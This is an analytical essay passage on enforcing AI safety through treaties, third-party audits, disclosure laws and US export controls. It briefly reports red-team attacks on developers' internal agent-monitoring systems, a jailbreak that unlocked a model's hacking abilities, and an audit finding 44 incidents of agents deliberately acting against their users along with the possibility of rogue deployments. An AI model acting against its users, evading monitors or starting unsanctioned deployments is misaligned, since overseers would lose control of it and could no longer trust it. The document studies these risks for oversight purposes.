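In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, governments tried to remove part of this delay. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

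The mechanism, known as snapback, could not be vetoed, but like any such penalty it depended on a government willing to trigger it. Iran openly exceeded the first limit in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Britain, France and Germany held off for six years because they wanted to keep negotiating and feared that Iran would expel the inspectors. They triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule 30 days later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

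An AI treaty could instead have the penalty start when the inspectorate finds a breach. In the earlier example of a secret training run, this would cut the response from 150 days to 105, because governments would not spend 45 days deciding. The penalty could also be built into the chips. Under one proposal, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, so it stops if the inspectorate does not renew the licence. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, three include some form of firmware licensing and four include kill switches.

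Such a switch would be dangerous because whoever controlled it could disable a rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and a hacker who stole it could do the same. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action taken through verification equipment. Requiring joint approval makes abuse less likely but brings back some of the delay.

False alarms are the other danger. Suppose that one monitored site in 100 is cheating, and that a check catches 95 percent of cheaters but also flags 5 percent of honest sites. After one alarm, the chance that the site is really cheating is

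(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 16 percent.

An automatic penalty would therefore punish an honest operator five times out of six. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises to 78 percent, and a third alarm raises it to almost 99 percent. The checks have to use different methods, because two power meters with the same flaw will give the same wrong reading. This is the best argument for having several of Baker and colleagues' layers even if one of them seems good enough.

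The severity of the penalty should depend on how sure the inspectors are. If *C* is the harm done by penalising an honest state and *H* is the harm prevented by penalising a cheater, a penalty is worth imposing when the probability of cheating exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). A short halt in chip deliveries does little harm. If *H* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10 percent, and one alarm is enough. For shutting down the site, *C* might be half of *H*, so the threshold is 33 percent and inspectors should wait for a second alarm. Broad sanctions for which *C* is nine times *H* would need a probability of 90 percent, and so a third alarm. The halt in deliveries could safely start automatically, as long as deliveries resume if inspectors find nothing.

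A treaty should never trigger an automatic return to racing. If a false alarm led the United States to restart a forbidden training run, Chinese monitors would correctly report an American violation, and China would restart as well. Each government would then have accurate evidence that the other had broken the treaty, though neither had intended to cheat.

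## Audits of AI companies

Treaty inspectors cannot start work until governments sign a treaty, but outside examiners already work inside several AI companies at the companies' invitation. Much of what outsiders want to know about a developer is private, such as how its unreleased models behave and whether it ran the tests it promised. An auditor reads confidential records, tests the models and publishes a conclusion that people without access can use.

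An audit restrains an AI company through the people who act on its findings, and it only provides information if nobody has to act on them. A board can postpone a release, investors can sell their shares, customers can buy elsewhere, and a regulator with the necessary powers can impose a fine.

Audits can make insurance more expensive for careless developers. Suppose half of all developers have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage, and the other half have a 5 percent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone about $30 million a year. If audits distinguish them, careful developers pay $10 million and careless ones pay $50 million. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect audits to help create such a market, since some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether. But premiums reflect only the damage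 an insurer would have to pay for, so they would not discourage a developer from risking a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure.

### Who commissions the audit and who pays

The developer usually commissions the audit and negotiates the terms in a confidential contract, so it can look for a lenient auditor. Banning fees that depend on the findings does not remove the pressure to be lenient, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable.

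Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, public registers of financial ties, and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions typically limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 10 or 15 percent. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each, so it would need other business or a looser limit. They would rather stop developers from paying their auditors directly, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

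Financial auditing is a possible model for AI audits, though it has sometimes failed. Listed companies routinely show outside auditors their most sensitive accounts, and they cannot legally skip the audit in a bad year. But in 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

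METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has examined several leading developers, avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

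*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories, and some METR staff have strong social ties to developers' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. METR disclosed the ties itself, and it could manage them by choosing who works on which audit. Its dependence on developers for access is harder to fix, because donors can fund an audit but cannot provide that access.

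### One model or the whole company

An audit can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Auditors might examine a public model and never see a riskier internal one. They might test a configuration that the company changes the following week, perhaps by connecting the model to a new tool. Safe parts can also form an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can cause the same harm when it runs as an agent and works through many small steps. A company can also protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

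Suppose a company uses 20 models and one is far more dangerous than the rest. Auditors who test three at random have a 15 percent chance of picking it. If the company chooses the three, it could leave that model out.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of computing power are especially useful because a large gap in them could mean the company trained a model it did not disclose.

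### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, and would gain from more auditing. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

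| Level | Typical length | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors send questions to several versions of a model, read its step-by-step reasoning and can switch off its safety filters. They also see selected documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, as well as obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But they rely on the company's own statements for much of the rest, so they cannot rule out hidden models, deliberate concealment or abilities that only a skilled tester would uncover.

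AAL-2 adds partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing power and interviews across several departments. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that they are examining the model customers use. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results and written rules that nobody follows. A company that concealed an entire training run could still pass.

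At AAL-3, auditors have full access to every model and can examine any decision or system they choose. Automatic monitoring continues for years, and someone other than the developer pays. The auditors could rule out most concealment, including a major secret training run if the computing records are good enough. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone, such as a rival government, who expects the company to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Much of this depends on the verification technology described in the previous section. Such an audit should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but not methods of evasion that its designers didn't foresee.

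Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This is realistic but modest, since neither level reliably detects fraud. The main obstacles to going further are companies' worries about exposing their secrets and a shortage of qualified auditors, rather than money. At the prices used earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s holds about $3.1 billion worth of chips, so an audit costing $5 million a year would add less than 0.2 percent to that amount.

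A stricter audit can also verify a claim that has little to do with safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, points out that developers don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Until there is, auditors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because other experts may interpret it differently.

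### Testing the safeguards

Aviation owes its strong safety record partly to outside approval of designs and compulsory reporting of incidents. Industry leaders supported the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. US regulators later relied too heavily on Boeing when certifying the 737 MAX, delegating much of the work to the company's own employees, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI auditor who reads only the developer's test results would make a similar mistake.

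METR has tried to break some safeguards itself. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

A developer may also refuse to show auditors something. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do, unless the developer has a good reason for refusing. Otherwise a developer that hid a problem would get a better report than one that disclosed it.

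### Redaction, publication and follow-up

Before an audit report is published, the developer reads the draft and can correct mistakes. It may also want to remove secrets, but an unlimited right to do so would let it remove embarrassing evidence too. Under the terms of METR's latest work at Anthropic, the company could redact anything that was not public. But METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

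Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted audit report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Readers of the redacted report know that something important is missing, but they cannot judge it. The full version would be more useful to a regulator that could also order the company to act.

Auditors who hold secrets are a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

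After publication, somebody should check whether the company has fixed the problems. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR reviewed both the original report and Anthropic's planned changes, and promised another review if the final version differed significantly. Such follow-up is good practice, but Anthropic faced no penalty for publishing a weak argument.

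When the outside testing began, OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs. In October it announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have also found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing a model. Such fixes are the easiest kind of follow-up because the developer sacrifices little. No published audit has yet led a developer to give up a model it wanted to release.

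### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

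METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It judged that they could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

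The companies could redact or anonymise their own information but had no right to approve the final report. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements but acknowledged remaining weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

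A clean report is less reassuring when companies can withdraw silently. If a fifth company had joined, seen troubling results and withdrawn, readers would not have known. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. That may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but customers need comparisons to choose the safest developer. Developers need them too, because OpenAI's promise, for example, depends on knowing whether a rival has comparable safeguards.

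### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

The most detailed assessment of a single developer in 2026 dealt with the automation of AI research, the danger that most worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

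METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

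Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Its estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration is a judgement rather than a measurement. The tests also have clear answers, so they may not predict progress on messier work.

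METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Publishing Anthropic's methods could intensify the race, because in Gan's model a follower makes most of its early progress by learning what the leader has already worked out. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but competitors then have to trust METR on the most important findings, and a Chinese developer or government has little reason to do so. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to rivals.

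### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain below a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

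The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at that rate and AI plausibly explains the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

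A measurement this uncertain cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9, the true figure has about a 40 percent chance of exceeding two. A company should act as if it has crossed a threshold like this until the evidence clearly shows otherwise, as Anthropic did with the weapons tests of Claude Opus 4.

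In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). METR published its findings on November 5, and Cotra concluded from them that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models. The audit may have hastened the announcement, though the company was already close to making it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and misleading investors carries legal penalties that misleading readers of a risk report may not.

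### How quickly findings go out of date

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 28, 2025 and November 5, 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic released at least four major models, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, as well as smaller models. Even if there were as many reviews as major releases, each review covered only part of the company's risks, and some appeared long after the models they described.

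The August report covered models as of July 15, so its figures were 113 days old when METR's review appeared. Opus 5.5 had come out by then. If the next review followed three months later, readers would be relying on evidence almost seven months old just before that review appeared. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those seven months as it once made in about 13.

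METR's four-company report aged even more. Its assessment period ended in mid-March, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Periodic audits are also slow to catch violations. If audits start every three months, the next one begins an average of about 46 days after a problem arises. If it takes 11 weeks, as METR's examination at Anthropic did, the total delay is about 123 days. In the earlier example, a secret training run had to be detected within 90 days to leave enough time for the response. Auditors could report urgent problems before finishing, but only if their contract allowed it.

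Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would continuously monitor the models' behavior and any changes the company made to their settings. Auditors would state the conditions each finding depended on, and the finding would lapse or lose its rating if those conditions changed. Customers could then see when an approval no longer applied to the model on sale.

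Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

If such a team noticed a secret training run within two weeks, and the rest of the response took 90 days as before, somebody could stop the run after 104 days instead of 213. Continuous access would also make it harder for a company to prepare in advance to impress the auditors. But even this response would be too slow to prevent harms that take only hours.

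Access does not give the evaluators authority. Dario Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever power METR has. A contract could reduce this difference by guaranteeing access for several years, requiring the company to announce any early termination, and letting the evaluators take urgent concerns directly to the board.

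### Which developers admit outsiders

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in assessing frontier risks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations. The signatories of September's White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Laws requiring developers to admit auditors could make participation depend less on goodwill.

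METR names no Chinese partner. This is weak evidence of whether Chinese developers admit other examiners, since they would probably find it easier to open their records to a Chinese institution than to an American nonprofit. For the same reason, even a rigorous audit by an American or Chinese institution might not persuade the other country's government.

Outsiders can examine many Chinese models without permission once the weights are public. They can study the internals of an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, retrain it and look for hidden abilities, which is deeper access than an AAL-1 auditor gets. But they cannot learn from the weights how the company made its decisions, how well it protects its other models, or what it is training next.

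Developers that accept audits are at a disadvantage when their rivals do not, because they spend time on the audits and expose their weaknesses. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by buying only from audited developers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would put pressure on any company that wanted government business, whatever its nationality, but not on a developer whose users download its models for free.

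## Laws that require disclosure or access before release

The audits described so far depend on a developer's consent, but a government can make openness compulsory. By December 2026 the European Union, California and China had done so in different ways, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The United States has no comparable federal statute. The federal government relies on a voluntary testing arrangement, and developers know that it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

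| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | China: filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; safety duties start at about 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above both Californian thresholds | Public AI services that could influence opinion |
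| **Time to report an incident** | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 4 hours for a serious network incident |
| **Outside audit** | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | No | No | No, but officials test the service |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |
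| **Power to stop a release** | Yes, but developers need no prior approval | No | No | Yes |

### Europe's regulator learns more than the public

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

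Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets out the details. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign in 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories of that chapter give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a risk report on each new model. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them would help reduce the risk.

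These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrections, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

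So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission has not named (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*). In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during their cybersecurity tests (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). By early December the office had not announced any fines or blocked any models.

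The office may lack the staff to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one person for each company that received a request.

### California's law and New York's copy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

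California's law lets the state's attorney general enforce a developer's safety framework, which was previously a voluntary promise. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can legally loosen a safeguard as long as it publishes the change. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California's most prominent action against a frontier developer is its November lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face.

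New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The 2026 amendments replaced most of the text with California's, dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

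The fines differ much more than the duties. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $10 million by releasing a model early without the required risk report. The largest European fine would be $600 million, so even a 2 percent chance of paying it would outweigh the gain. California's $1 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain, unless a court counted many separate violations. The state laws therefore depend mainly on publicity and companies' reluctance to break the law.

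### China's tests before launch

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the mainland public a service that could influence opinion, which includes most public chatbots. Provincial officials test the service first, and the national office then decides whether to accept the filing. More than 700 services had completed the process by the end of 2025.

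Under a national standard in force since November 2025, the assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer. Most of the risks the standard covers concern content, including political content. A minimum percentage may be adequate for offensive answers, but a model that gave usable weapons instructions once in 1,000 answers could still pass.

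The public learns little from the process. The regulator publishes a list of the services it has accepted, but the companies do not have to publish their risk assessments.

Chinese officials have more experience removing AI products than Western officials do. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse, they took action against more than 3,500 products, including services that had skipped the required filing. But the rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model internally without filing it, and publishing the weights for foreign users may not require a filing either.

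### Thirty days for the US government

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It closely resembles a mandatory reporting rule from the Biden era that Trump had revoked on the first day of the second term, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

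1. A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences first.

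The order sets a maximum of thirty days, and a developer could offer less or nothing. It also rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system took three weeks, so a month is enough for one serious examination but leaves little time to fix any problems found. The arrangement covers only hacking, but a model could also be dangerous because it helps to make biological weapons or evades its developer's control.

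The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers might decline to take part and that the government might define covered models too narrowly. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models on federal computers would attract attackers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government also used compulsion. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

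The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

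Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

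On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable on July 1 (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. But officials did not make clear what had changed, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

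Commerce's letter took effect the same evening, whereas governments in the earlier example of a secret training run needed 15 days to carry out a response they had already agreed on. No treaty, audit or disclosure law described so far could have withdrawn a model worldwide that quickly. But the order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and obeyed. The order also left a large gap, because it did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company.

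### Is using a model an export?

The restriction's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But it applied the restriction to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

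A person who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the Commerce Department might argue that access still amounts to transferring the technology. Foreign developers can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make access an export.

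An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court could settle the question.

### The case for a fast power

The government's best argument is that a slower procedure might have left a dangerous tool in use. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could have given users a working cyber weapon, and negotiations with Anthropic had failed. A public hearing could have revealed the method to attackers. Secrecy is also useful in routine tests, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

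A short suspension, like the halt in chip deliveries discussed earlier, can be worth imposing before officials have proof. But a wrongful suspension does more harm the longer it lasts, so officials should soon have to produce stronger evidence to continue it.

Even critics accept part of this case. Five senators said in an August letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the administration may have had real security concerns and that the government cannot be passive. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process that Congress has written into law.

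### Secret standards and room for favouritism

The most immediate objection is that developers cannot tell what would trigger a ban. Commerce did not give details of its concern in its letter to Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. The senators asked officials to publish their criteria, name the people who decide and let companies submit evidence. Without knowing the threshold, a developer can't tell whether a model needs fixing before release, and may hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one.

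*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. After a freedom of information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit. It then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, but hiding the appeals process or the list of responsible officials does not stop hackers from learning a jailbreak.

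Secret standards also make political abuse easier. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration wanted to punish the company. The evidence does not prove this, because a government can dislike a company and still be right about its model. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company if the president's family had invested in its rival.

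After June 12, developers had reason to treat the voluntary arrangement as compulsory. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration reportedly approved a wide release on July 8. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, argues that the order had created an involuntary approval system from the start. There was no published rule for either company to break.

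The power also falls mainly on American developers. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they cannot withdraw a Chinese model that is already available elsewhere. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once someone has published a model's weights, controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

Congress could keep suspensions fast while making them much less arbitrary. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately on a published ground, but end the suspension after 14 days unless a judge had seen evidence that the danger was real. The judge could hear classified evidence in private. The Center for American Progress also recommends a temporary power subject to court review. The law should cover every developer that offers a model in the United States, so that complying would not put American companies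 at a disadvantage there.

### What each deadline is counted from

Most disclosure duties apply after an event such as an accident, because legislators can define an accident more easily than a dangerous model, and reporting one does not delay a product. The timing of access before release depends on a date the developer chooses. Such access can reveal a danger before the public uses the model, but it may delay a company while its rivals move ahead.

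Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred.

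Suppose an AI agent attacks another company and its developer takes five days to recognise the agent as its own. If the attack counts as a reportable incident in each place, the developer has until day 8 to report it to New York, day 10 to the EU and day 20 to California. A six-hour attack would have ended long before these deadlines, though the reports could still help officials warn other targets or stop a similar attack. China's four-hour deadline is much shorter, but it applies to network incidents rather than dangerous model behaviour in general, and operators still have to notice the incident.

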